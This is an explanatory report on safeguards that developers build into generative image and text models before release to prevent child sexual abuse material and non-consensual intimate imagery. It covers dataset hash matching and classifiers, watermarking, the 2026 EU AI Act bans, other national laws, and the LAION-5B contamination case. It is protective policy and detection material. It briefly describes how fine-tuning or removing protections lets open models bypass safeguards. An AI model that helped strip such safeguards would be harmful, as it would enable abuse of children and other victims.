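# Safeguards built into generative AI models before release: training-data filtering, watermarking and their limits

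## What are pre-release safeguards, and what are they meant to prevent?

Pre-release safeguards are protections that a developer builds into a generative AI model before the public can use it. Generative models produce new text, images, video or sound on request, and some people use them to make sexual images of children, fake nudes of people they know, or convincing recordings of events that never took place. The two safeguards that get the most attention are training-data filtering and marking. Filtering removes chosen material, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM), from the data the model will learn from, and is meant to prevent harmful content. Marking gives each output a machine-readable sign that an AI made it, and is meant to make AI content identifiable. A developer can do one of these well and still fail at the other.

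Most of this work falls to the provider, the company or person that places a model on the market. A deployer, such as a photo app that rents access to another firm's generator, then uses the model. People sometimes call these generators "high-risk", which here means only that they are prone to serious misuse. In the EU's AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category with its own list, which includes software that employers use to sort job applicants. An image generator does not enter that category merely because people can abuse it.

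### How a model gets from data to the public

A text-to-image model is trained on captioned pictures, often billions of them, mostly from the web. The dominant type is the diffusion model. During training, software adds random noise to a picture and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), until the model can remove the noise well, using the caption as a guide. To produce a new picture, the model starts from pure noise. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) explains that the system splits the user's request, or prompt, into small pieces, matches them with visual patterns from training, and removes noise step by step until the picture fits the words.

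An image model usually produces a new image with the traits of its training data, so the contents of the dataset matter a great deal. Removing abuse images may not be enough, because a model that has learned from ordinary photographs of children and from adult pornography may be able to combine the two in a picture unlike anything in its dataset. This ability is called concept combination.

A language model first learns by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further on example answers and on ratings of its replies, and at this stage they can also teach it to refuse certain requests. Training a finished model further on a small extra dataset is called fine-tuning. Developers do this routinely, and anyone else who has the model's parameters can do it too.

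The form of release determines who has the parameters. A closed-weight model stays on the provider's machines, and users send requests to it through the provider's service. The provider can monitor and block those requests and quickly change the rules. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own computer and alter it. The provider sees none of this and cannot recall the copies.

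### Where each safeguard sits

The first safeguard a company can build into an image generator is to filter the dataset before training. Engineers can compare each file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images (hash matching). They can also use classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, to look for abuse images that are on no list. They remove and report what they find. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidelines that the child-protection non-profit Thorn drew up with All Tech Is Human and several AI companies, also asks developers to address concept combination in datasets that contain both depictions of children and adult sexual content. A stricter method, child filtering, removes every image of a child, however innocent.

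Once the model exists, the company can change the model itself. Concept erasure, for instance, alters the parameters so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept. Testers then try to make the model misbehave, a practice known as red teaming, and the engineers repair what the testers break. (For abuse imagery this is awkward, because a successful test could itself create illegal material.)

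Next the company builds a service around the model. One filter checks each prompt and blocks requests for abusive content, and another checks each finished picture before the user sees it. These filters run while the public is using the model, but the company has to build them before release. Software also marks the output, either with a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the content itself, or with metadata, which is a cryptographically signed record of origin that accompanies the file. Finally, the company decides how to distribute the model, including its licence, its terms of use, which sites may host it, and whether to publish the weights at all.

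The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, gives much the same list of preventive measures in its *Briefly*, and observes that closed services have business reasons to adopt them even where the law doesn't require it. Open models are harder to safeguard. Data filtering and concept erasure shape the model's parameters, so their effects carry over to downloaded copies, but prompt and output filters are separate software that anyone running a copy can leave out. Fine-tuning can also undo the effects of careful data curation, as Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out.

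Several of these safeguards are detectors, and two rates describe how good a detector is. The true positive rate, which engineers often call "recall", is the share of target items that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of all other items that it wrongly flags. For example, a dataset of 10,000 images might contain 10 abuse images. A classifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless images. More than nine in ten of the roughly 109 flagged images would be harmless, even though both rates sound excellent. In a dataset of five billion images, a 1% false positive rate means roughly fifty million wrong flags. The same arithmetic applies to a watermark detector, where a false positive is a genuine photograph wrongly flagged as AI-made.

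### Why a watermark does not stop an abuse image

A watermark goes into a picture during generation or just after it, so a detector can find the mark only once the picture exists and its maker has it. If he keeps the picture to himself, nobody may ever run a detector on it. If he sends it round a school, the girl in it is no less humiliated because software can show that it is synthetic, which most of her classmates may already know.

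Marks can still help analysts sort AI-generated files from real ones. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos in incoming reports as AI-generated, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The companies that submitted the reports had flagged just over 11,000 as AI-generated, although the reporting form had included a checkbox for this since October 2023. A reliable mark would spare analysts some of that work. It would also help with content that no prevention filter is designed to catch, such as a faked speech by a politician, which is objectionable only because it is presented as real. A mark is evidence that AI made a file, but a missing mark is only weak evidence that a camera did, because many generators don't add one.

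### The material and the people it harms

CSAM means sexually explicit depictions of people under 18. Thorn's definition includes lewd images and images that focus on the genitals, even if the child is not engaged in sexual activity. National laws differ in some details, including who counts as a minor. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM created or altered with a generative model. It includes wholly synthetic images and real photographs altered with AI, for example with a "nudify" tool, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

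Both definitions cover images and video. NCMEC reports that people have also used some text generators to write instructions for abusing a child, avoiding detection and destroying evidence.

Non-consensual intimate imagery is the wider term for intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. It includes real photographs that a former partner leaks as well as fakes, and the victims are often adults. Sexual images of adults are legal in many countries, so whether one is abusive depends on the person's identity and lack of consent. A filter cannot determine either from the pixels alone, a difficulty that CSAM does not pose.

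Much AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) has real victims. Some offenders fine-tune models on photographs of known victims and produce new abuse images of people whose original abuse may have ended years ago. Others start from a harmless picture of a child they know. NCMEC counts more than 275 identified direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Strangers also use such images for blackmail. When a child refuses to send a nude, the offender makes one and threatens to publish it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an analysis of financial sexual extortion reports in which 11% of the cases with identifiable tactics involved fabricated sexual images of the child. They also cite a survey in which one in ten minors knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other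 children.

Synthetic abuse images also make investigations harder. Police and analysts study abuse images for clues to a child's identity and location so they can reach children who are still in danger. Every realistic synthetic image adds to the material they have to search. Investigators may look for a child who does not exist or, worse, dismiss an image of a real child as fake. AI editing of a real photograph can also obscure details that would have led them to the victim. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds abuse imagery online and has it removed, describes defendants claiming in court that real recordings of abuse are AI fakes. IWF analysts often recognise synthetic material only because they already know the victim whose likeness it uses.

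Ó Ciardha and colleagues hold that viewing AI-generated CSAM may also make abuse seem normal and draw in people who would not otherwise have offended. They reject the suggestion that it could serve as a harmless substitute. The evidence for these effects is thinner than for the direct harms. The paper presents this route into offending as a possibility, and part of its case rests on work that predates today's image generators. The other harms justify safeguards without this argument.

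### What the official counts include

Among the files its analysts assessed, the IWF recorded 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse for 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The other 4,586 were still images, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded that year, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. "Realistic" means that an image could pass for a photograph. The IWF separately listed 81 AI-generated cartoon-like images. The total of 8,029 is not the number of children depicted, since some makers produce long series of the same child.

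The newest figure, which excludes videos, is for January to June 2026. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images as criminal in those six months, more than in all of 2025. Her 2025 total of 4,512 is slightly lower than the IWF's own, but the rise is about 40% using either total.

The 2025 total of 8,029 files was 14% higher than the previous year's, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). That implies around 7,000 files in 2024, nearly all of them still images. If the IWF counted both years in the same way, still images fell by about a third in 2025 while videos rose sharply, and the 2026 figure is partly a rebound. Reports rose faster than files. The IWF received 491 reports with realistic AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 193, according to The Independent's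 *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The 14% and 154% increases are compatible because one report can hold many files.

British children can also report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports containing imagery that the child believed was faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). These figures include images edited without AI and images that fall below the criminal threshold.

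NCMEC's figures are far larger and harder to interpret. Its CyberTipline, which takes reports from companies and the public, received 21.3 million reports in total in 2025, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* links 1.5 million of them to generative AI. But more than 1.1 million of those came from Amazon, which had detected potential CSAM in AI training datasets, and they contained nothing that could lead police to an offender or a victim. Because these reports resulted from a safeguard, they are a poor measure of how much abuse imagery people make with AI. NCMEC's current tally of AI-linked reports for 2025 excludes them and stands at more than 400,000.

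Even that number includes many reports not identified as involving AI-generated CSAM. In over 200,000 of the reports, NCMEC could not tell what part AI had played. About 12,000 more concerned training data, and about 3,000 concerned other uses such as abusive chats. The remaining reports, roughly 182,000, concerned people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM. Of these, 145,000 involved someone using an AI tool on an existing abuse file, with no text prompt in the report; 30,000 involved an upload together with a prompt; and 7,000 involved users who generated or possessed the finished material.

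Comparisons over time are just as unreliable. NCMEC logged 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. It attributes part of the increase to more AI companies reporting, and to those companies reporting more kinds of event, including failed attempts. Companies also report more when they search more thoroughly. Both organisations' figures mostly exclude images that people make on their own computers and never share, as well as intimate fakes of adults, which neither organisation set out to count.

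## What are developers required or pledged to do to prevent sexual abuse imagery?

The European Union now requires many AI generators to have safeguards against sexual abuse imagery before they can be put on the market. Two new prohibitions in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, began to apply on 2 December 2026, one covering non-consensual intimate imagery and the other child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A provider can break either of them without intending harm, by offering a capable generator with poor safeguards.

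The European Commission's proposal of November 2025, which was meant to simplify the AI Act, contained no such ban. In March 2026, the member states' governments added one in their negotiating position and the European Parliament added its own version, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Earlier that year, people had used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make countless sexualised fakes of real people, including children. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, says this probably brought the problem more public attention than it had ever had. The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dates from 8 July 2026 and gave companies until December to adapt their systems.

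### What the EU ban covers

The ban on intimate imagery is Article 5(1)(ba) of the amended Act, given in full in a law firm's marked-up version, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It covers AI systems that generate or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. Consent must be explicit, informed, freely given and specific to that generation or alteration, so someone who once posted a nude of herself has not thereby agreed to a fake one. Because the person must be identifiable and the material realistic, the ban does not cover a photorealistic nude of an invented adult or a crude cartoon of a politician.

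Article 5(1)(bb) bans CSAM, using definitions from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. The ban applies even if nobody is identifiable, and regardless of consent. Köver notes that it includes wholly synthetic images. But the directive's definition requires material to visually depict a child, so the ban appears not to cover the written instructions for abuse that some text generators have produced.

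The exceptions are narrow. For intimate imagery, an edit does not count if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. Brightening a photograph taken on a nudist beach, for example, does not count. That exception doesn't apply to CSAM. The only defence for CSAM is "without right", which depends on national law and can cover some criminal investigations and authorised testing of AI systems, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from INHOPE, the international association of hotlines that take reports of abuse material.

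### When a provider breaks it

The simplest way to violate the Act is to offer a system intended to produce the banned material. The intended purpose is determined from what the provider publishes, including its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A website that advertises that it can undress the woman in any photograph is therefore illegal, even if it has a filter. Under the Act, a company is also a provider if it has someone else develop the system and sells it under its own name, so the operator of a nudify app cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the firm that built it.

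An operator might try to get round this by changing the advertising. It could call the product a "body editor" and require users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photograph has agreed. But the ban also reaches systems that have some other purpose, if three things are true of them:

- The banned material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions.
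- A user can obtain it without "significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" it.

The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and allow the provider "to correct observed or reported misuse". A tick box that anyone can click would be hard to defend as a reliable safeguard.

This part of the ban matters most to mainstream developers, because it applies to general image generators and chatbots as well as to nudify apps. If a photo editor returns a realistic nude whenever a user uploads a portrait and asks for one in plain words, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, and the user has modified nothing, so compliance depends on the safeguards. A one-off image that nobody can obtain again would probably not be "reproducible". Fine-tuning a model on photographs of a victim is a harder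 case. It changes the model's parameters, which sounds like a significant technical modification, but some tools only require the user to upload a folder of pictures and wait. The Act doesn't define "significant" for this purpose.

The law doesn't set a failure rate either. If users make 100,000 abusive requests and a filter blocks 99% of them, the system still answers 1,000. A provider would say that 99% is as good as current filters get and therefore "reasonable". A regulator could answer that the filter doesn't "reliably" prevent the material, since each of the 1,000 fake nudes is a foreseeable injury. Both words are in the same sentence of the law, and nobody will know which carries more weight until a court or regulator decides a case. Because providers also have a duty to correct misuse, one that learns of a way round its filter and leaves it open for months will struggle to call its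 safeguards adequate, even if the filter was good on the day of release.

The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, suggest what lawmakers expect. They discuss training-data filtering, refusal training (teaching a model to decline certain requests), classifiers on inputs and outputs, moderation of prompts, and review of finished content, according to a client briefing, Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties, so these measures are options rather than requirements. The Commission published draft guidelines on how the bans apply the day the bans took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they had a final official reading of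 the phrase that decides most cases.

The Act regulates the result and leaves the method to the provider. It doesn't generally apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market. Article 5 doesn't require a company to clean even a badly contaminated training dataset, for instance, if safeguards around the finished system reliably prevent the banned output, although possessing the dataset may break other laws. The ban takes effect at release, but in practice it binds developers earlier because an unsafe system cannot lawfully go on sale.

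### Users and open models

The Act forbids people who use a generator, whom it calls "deployers", to use any system for the purpose of making the banned material, even a system that is itself legal. But its definition of "deployer" excludes anyone who uses AI "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". On a plain reading, this part of the ban doesn't cover a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, so his case falls to criminal law. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise the publication of such fakes by June 2027, where publication is likely to cause serious harm.

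Free and open-source systems are exempt from much of the AI Act, but not from Article 5. Anyone who releases one on the EU market has to meet the same test as a closed service, even though other people can later remove the safeguards. According to Köver, anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its protections, is liable for the modified system under the new rules, because it counts as a new development. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned against holding the original developers responsible for every conceivable misuse by others.

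The Act may also not cover hobbyists. It counts a system as available on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. That clearly includes a company that gives its model away to attract customers, but it may not include an anonymous hobbyist who uploads a modified generator and earns nothing from it. Such a person would also be difficult to find.

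### Fines and the first days of enforcement

Violating the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with sales of €100 billion could in theory be fined €7 billion. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A nudify business with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €140,000. This is a much weaker threat than the €35 million figure suggests, and it applies to the kind of company the ban most obviously targets. An order to leave the market is probably a greater danger to such a business.

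National authorities do most of the enforcing, alongside the European Commission's AI regulator, the AI Office. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that also regulates telecoms and energy networks, is responsible. It has received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act. Ireland's AI Office was only five months old when the ban began, though Meta, Google and other large technology companies have their European headquarters there. Individuals and organisations can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026).

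The Commission itself first acted under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. On 2 December it demanded information from Meta, from Apple about its App Store, and from Google about its search engine and Play store. It asked whether nudify apps were available or spreading through these services, and what the companies were doing about them. Many users find the generators through these services, though the companies are not accused of building them. Unlike anonymous website operators, the companies are easy to identify and have a lot to lose. A request for information is an early step and does not imply that a company has broken the law.

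Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it was "not nearly enough" to take such images down afterwards or to be open about them. This is an argument for treating prevention and marking as separate duties. The AI Act also contains marking duties, with a lower maximum fine for breaching them.

*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still reachable from the EU on the afternoon of the ban's first day. Together the sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation made the count for Green members of the European Parliament, who commissioned it to press for faster enforcement.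 There is still little reason to doubt the number, since it is easy to check whether a website loads. But no authority could have completed a case within hours, so the count is more useful as a baseline than as a judgment of the ban. A count in mid-2027 would be far more informative.

### What other countries require

Australia imposed binding duties earlier, through an industry standard that took effect in December 2024. It applies to "high impact" generative AI services, roughly those that people could use to produce CSAM and other seriously harmful material. Providers must put safeguards in place and keep testing and adjusting them, even if no one has misused the service. The standard also covers model distribution platforms, the websites from which people download models. These platforms must forbid such uses in their terms and act on violations. Courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5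 million.

The Australian rules have already had some effect. In 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, formally warned a British company that ran several popular nudify services, and the company then blocked Australian users. But users in countries where the services remained available could still upload photographs of anyone, including Australians.

The UK relies more on criminal law. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), issued in October 2026, gives police guidance on new offences that cover nudification tools. These offences criminalise the toolmaker as well as the user. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, took the same approach to CSAM. As introduced, it made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted for producing such material, with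 a maximum sentence of five years. An offence of this kind can apply before the tool has produced any images. But it depends on what the tool is for, so the UK offence as drafted in 2025 did not cover a general-purpose generator with careless safeguards, which the EU's ban does cover.

The EU is preparing something similar to the British offence. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to revise the 2011 directive to cover AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM. The agreement still needs formal adoption, after which each country must write it into national law, as INHOPE explains.

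In the United States, the main federal statutes punish conduct and regulate platforms once an image exists, but they don't make safeguards a condition of releasing a model. It is a crime to produce, distribute or possess CSAM, which includes computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real child. Online providers must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC when they become aware of it, but the reporting statute doesn't require them to look for it. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI fakes, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request.

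Some states go further. A 2025 Texas law, effective January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or distribute an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The law binds developers before release, but the word "sole" makes it very narrow, because a provider has a defense if it can show one genuine innocent purpose for its product. The same provider would still have to show that its safeguards were adequate under the EU's test.

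German criminal law shows why legislators might want a separate duty for providers. Sharing or possessing realistic depictions of child sexual abuse is a crime there, as it is for recordings of real abuse, so a user who generates and keeps such pictures commits an offence. Convicting the company behind the generator is much harder, because aiding a crime requires intent. German courts treat foreseeing a crime and accepting it as intent, so a provider that knows its tool is producing abuse images and does nothing could be convicted. A provider that never looked has a better defence, so a rule based only on what the provider knew gives it a reason not to find out. The AI Act mostly avoids this problem by using a standard of what was reasonably foreseeable.

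### What companies have promised

In April 2024, before most of these laws existed, ten companies committed to the Safety by Design principles organised by Thorn and All Tech Is Human. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The pledges covered more than closed services, since Civitai runs a website where people share image models, and Stability AI and Mistral AI release models that anyone can download.

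Under the principles, companies developing a model promise to source training data responsibly, to remove and report any CSAM they find in it, to test repeatedly whether the model can produce abusive content, and to build in ways of tracing its output. They promise to release a model only after evaluating it for child safety, and those that host other people's models promise to check those too. After release, they promise to keep abusive content off their services, to stop those services from spreading harmful tools, and to invest in better defences.

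On paper, the principles are more demanding than the EU ban in one important respect, because they cover training data. They also address concept combination, which a company could ignore under Article 5 if its output filters were good enough. But they are much weaker as obligations, because a company that breaks its promise pays no fine and there is no agreed way to measure terms such as "responsibly". The signatories agreed to publish documentation of their progress. Outsiders can use it to compare what companies promised with what they say they have done, but it doesn't replace an audit of the safeguards.

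Amazon's dataset reports, which swelled NCMEC's 2025 total, are at least some outside evidence that one signatory searches training data on a large scale. Amazon might well have done this even if it had not signed the pledge.

The larger weakness is that xAI, which developed Grok, was not among the original ten signatories, and neither was any operator of a nudify site. A voluntary pledge attracts companies that are willing to spend money to protect their reputations. The sites in the Agora count make their money from the images the principles are meant to prevent.

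## How does abuse material get into training data, and how is it found and removed?

The Safety by Design signatories promised to find and remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from their training data. CSAM can end up there by accident because image generators learn from billions of pictures, too many for anyone to look through.

The best-documented case is LAION-5B, once the largest public dataset of captioned images. LAION, a German non-profit, built it from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Software collected the address of each image in the archive and its alt text, the short description that web pages include for people who can't see the picture. LAION then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to help discard obvious mismatches, which left about 5.85 billion entries. Each entry contains a link, a caption and a few scores, including an estimate of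 how likely the image is to be sexually explicit. The dataset doesn't include the pictures themselves, so anyone who wants to train a model on it downloads them from the original sites.

Abuse images appear on the open web as well as in hidden parts of the internet. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* lists mainstream social media and popular adult video sites among the sources of the known CSAM in LAION-5B. Many such sites check pictures against lists of known abuse images, but usually only at upload. A picture uploaded before the site introduced this check, or before analysts listed it, can stay there for years, and a web crawler collects it with everything else.

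### The LAION-5B investigation

LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat in 2021 that the team had tried to remove abuse material but could not guarantee that all of it was gone, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). To find it, the team had used an image-recognition model and a list of unwanted terms. David Thiel, then the Stanford Internet Observatory's chief technologist, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that some of these terms made little sense. "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept that an image model has hardly learned, and people who post abuse images don't label them with it.

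Thiel began his own search in September 2023, after a tip about a suspicious caption. Because his team could not lawfully view abuse images, it needed a way to find them without looking. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods:

1. The team selected the entries that LAION's own scores rated most likely to be explicit and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images. Microsoft's servers fetched the pictures, so the team didn't have to.
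2. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose analysts can view such images. They weeded out errors and classified the rest.
3. It used the confirmed images as starting points for a similarity search. Software can represent a picture's content as a list of numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar numbers. In one part of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 further candidates, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.
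4. It ran a classifier from Thorn on pictures that PhotoDNA didn't recognise, and C3P checked those with the highest scores.
5. It compared exact fingerprints stored with the dataset against a list from NCMEC.

PhotoDNA accepted five queries a second by default, and checking the whole dataset at that speed would have taken about 37 years. The researchers therefore selected more than 32 million entries to examine, roughly half a percent of the total, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). They found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them.

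Both numbers are undercounts. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, though they may have worked when developers downloaded the pictures for training. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the real total was two to five times what he had found.

LAION (2023) withdrew the dataset on 19 December, the day before Stanford published. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from journalists a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable because the dataset stayed online in the meantime. Stanford did report the links to NCMEC and C3P so that the pictures themselves could be removed.

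### The cleaned version

Deleting the bad links and publishing the rest would have been dangerous, because anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions to get a list of links to CSAM. Thiel came to think the dataset should be scrapped or substantially rebuilt.

In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a version of its dataset with links to known abuse material removed (LAION, 2024). It already had fingerprints of the original images, which it had computed in early 2023 for another purpose. It compared them with more than 16 million fingerprints from the IWF and C3P, and with a list from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. It also removed about 65 million entries that had very high explicitness scores and suspicious keywords. Because these extra deletions hide the abuse links, people with old copies can delete everything that is missing from the new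 version without learning which links were illegal. A stricter version leaves out 176 million entries, including most of the pornography.

The true number of abuse images in the original LAION dataset could be well above 2,236, which is a count of links that matched lists of known material. LAION calls this figure a strict upper bound on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners, and cites it to refute claims of many thousands. But exact fingerprints miss altered copies, and no list contains images that analysts have never seen. The count also depends on which lists are used. C3P's list of 14 million fingerprints matched 1,129 links and the IWF's 2.2 million matched 18, while Thiel's list of only 3,114 matched 1,714. At least 1,089 of the links, nearly half, therefore matched only Thiel's list and would have stayed in the dataset if LAION had used just the two larger ones. However,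 many of the 2,236 links are probably dead.

### Old copies and finished models

LAION could not recall the copies that other people had downloaded, so it could only urge them to delete or clean those copies. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded all the pictures had CSAM on their drives, unless they had taken extraordinary measures.

Models already trained on the dataset were even harder to deal with. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open-weight image generator, was trained on parts of LAION-5B. Thiel estimated in 2023 that people had probably built thousands of other models from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stanford recommended that sites stop distributing versions without safeguards. Runway, which had released the model, removed it from the hosting site Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The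 removal made the original harder to find but did not affect copies already downloaded or models derived from it.

Stability AI, which had funded LAION-5B and helped develop Stable Diffusion, responded that it had trained its own models on a filtered subset and then adjusted them further. In July 2026 an expanded American class action accused the company of releasing Stable Diffusion 1.0 without adequate safeguards after training it on a dataset that contained explicit material, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs alleging CSAM* (2026). These allegations have not been proven.

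It isn't clear how much a few thousand abuse images among billions changed what the models could do. The models could already combine separate concepts, but in his report Thiel thought the abuse images probably had some influence beyond that. He was particularly concerned about identical copies of a picture, because repetition can reinforce a model's ability to reproduce a specific victim.

NudeNet, a smaller dataset of more than 700,000 images used to train nudity detectors, was far more contaminated. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes nearly 680 images, about one in every thousand, that the charity knows or suspects to be abusive or otherwise harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 show identified or known victims. The analysts did not search for abuse images that were new to them. The dataset had been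 available for download since June 2019, and the charity found more than 250 academic works that had cited it, used it or relied on a classifier trained on it. Some researchers had therefore been training safety tools on child sexual abuse material without knowing it.

### How to clean a dataset

A developer can start by not collecting anything from sites known to host abuse material. This is easy and keeps the material on those sites off the developer's machines. But it misses abuse images on mainstream platforms, which developers are unlikely to block. When LAION compared its links with the IWF's list of known addresses, it found one match.

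The next step is exact hash matching. A cryptographic hash turns a file into a short string of characters, and identical files give the same string. The comparison is fast, rarely flags an unrelated picture, and doesn't require anyone to see the image. But saving a picture at a different size or quality changes the string completely, so the copy no longer matches.

Perceptual hashing, which PhotoDNA uses, creates a fingerprint from what a picture looks like, so a resized copy gets almost the same fingerprint as the original. The software flags any picture whose fingerprint is within a chosen distance of a known abuse image's fingerprint. If the developer allows a larger distance, the software catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

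Neither kind of hash can detect an abuse image that is not on the list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, and its analysts review each file at least three times before adding it. These reviews make the list very trustworthy, but analysts can only review an image after someone has found and reported it. The list keeps growing, so a dataset that passed in January may fail in June, and developers need to repeat the check.

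Keywords and nudity scores can narrow the search for the rest, but they are poor evidence of abuse. Captions are often missing, misleading or in another language, and a nudity score can't distinguish a child from an adult. Both methods can also miss abuse images. LAION set its main threshold at 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 because nearly all the identified matches scored higher, but Thiel had sent it fingerprints of 92 detected images that scored lower. Thiel had also started with the highest-scoring entries, so his results probably understate how many abuse images have low scores.

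Developers rely mainly on classifiers to find abuse images that no analyst has seen. Classifiers miss some abuse images and wrongly flag other images, especially when a person's age is unclear, so human analysts have to confirm the results. Analysts also make mistakes, and C3P's staff could not determine the age of the person in some of the images Stanford referred to them.

### Why classifiers don't come first

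Suppose a dataset of 5 billion images contains 3,000 abusive ones, and a classifier catches them all but has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It will also flag about 5 million harmless images, so roughly one in 1,700 flagged images will be abusive. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each one flagged would need almost 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work.

Now suppose the developer runs the same classifier only on the 50 million images with the highest nudity scores, and that these include 2,700 of the 3,000 abuse images. The false alarms fall to about 50,000, and roughly one flag in 20 is correct. The real result would probably be worse, since a classifier is more likely to confuse CSAM with adult pornography than with unrelated images. The classifier also never examines the other 300 abuse images. Running exact hash lists over the entire dataset beforehand finds any of those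 300 that are already known, with almost no false alarms. Developers therefore match hashes and narrow the search before they run the classifier.

In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before training its models and flagged 1,098,047 as possible CSAM. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 and classed the other 99.6% as false positives. These false positives were still a small share of the harmless items scanned, fewer than one in 1,800, taking "billions" to mean at least two billion.

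According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), Amazon's tool compared files with a database of known CSAM, rather than classifying unknown images, and used what the company called an "over-inclusive threshold". This was sensible for cleaning a dataset, because Amazon removed every flagged item before training, and losing a million harmless pictures out of billions barely affects a model. The problem was that Amazon sent all the flags to NCMEC before anyone had checked them.

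### Reports that police can use

Removing an image from a dataset leaves the original online. A useful report to NCMEC includes the image's location, so that the host can take it down and police can look for the person who posted it. NCMEC could not act on Amazon's reports, which did not even include the file or its hash value.

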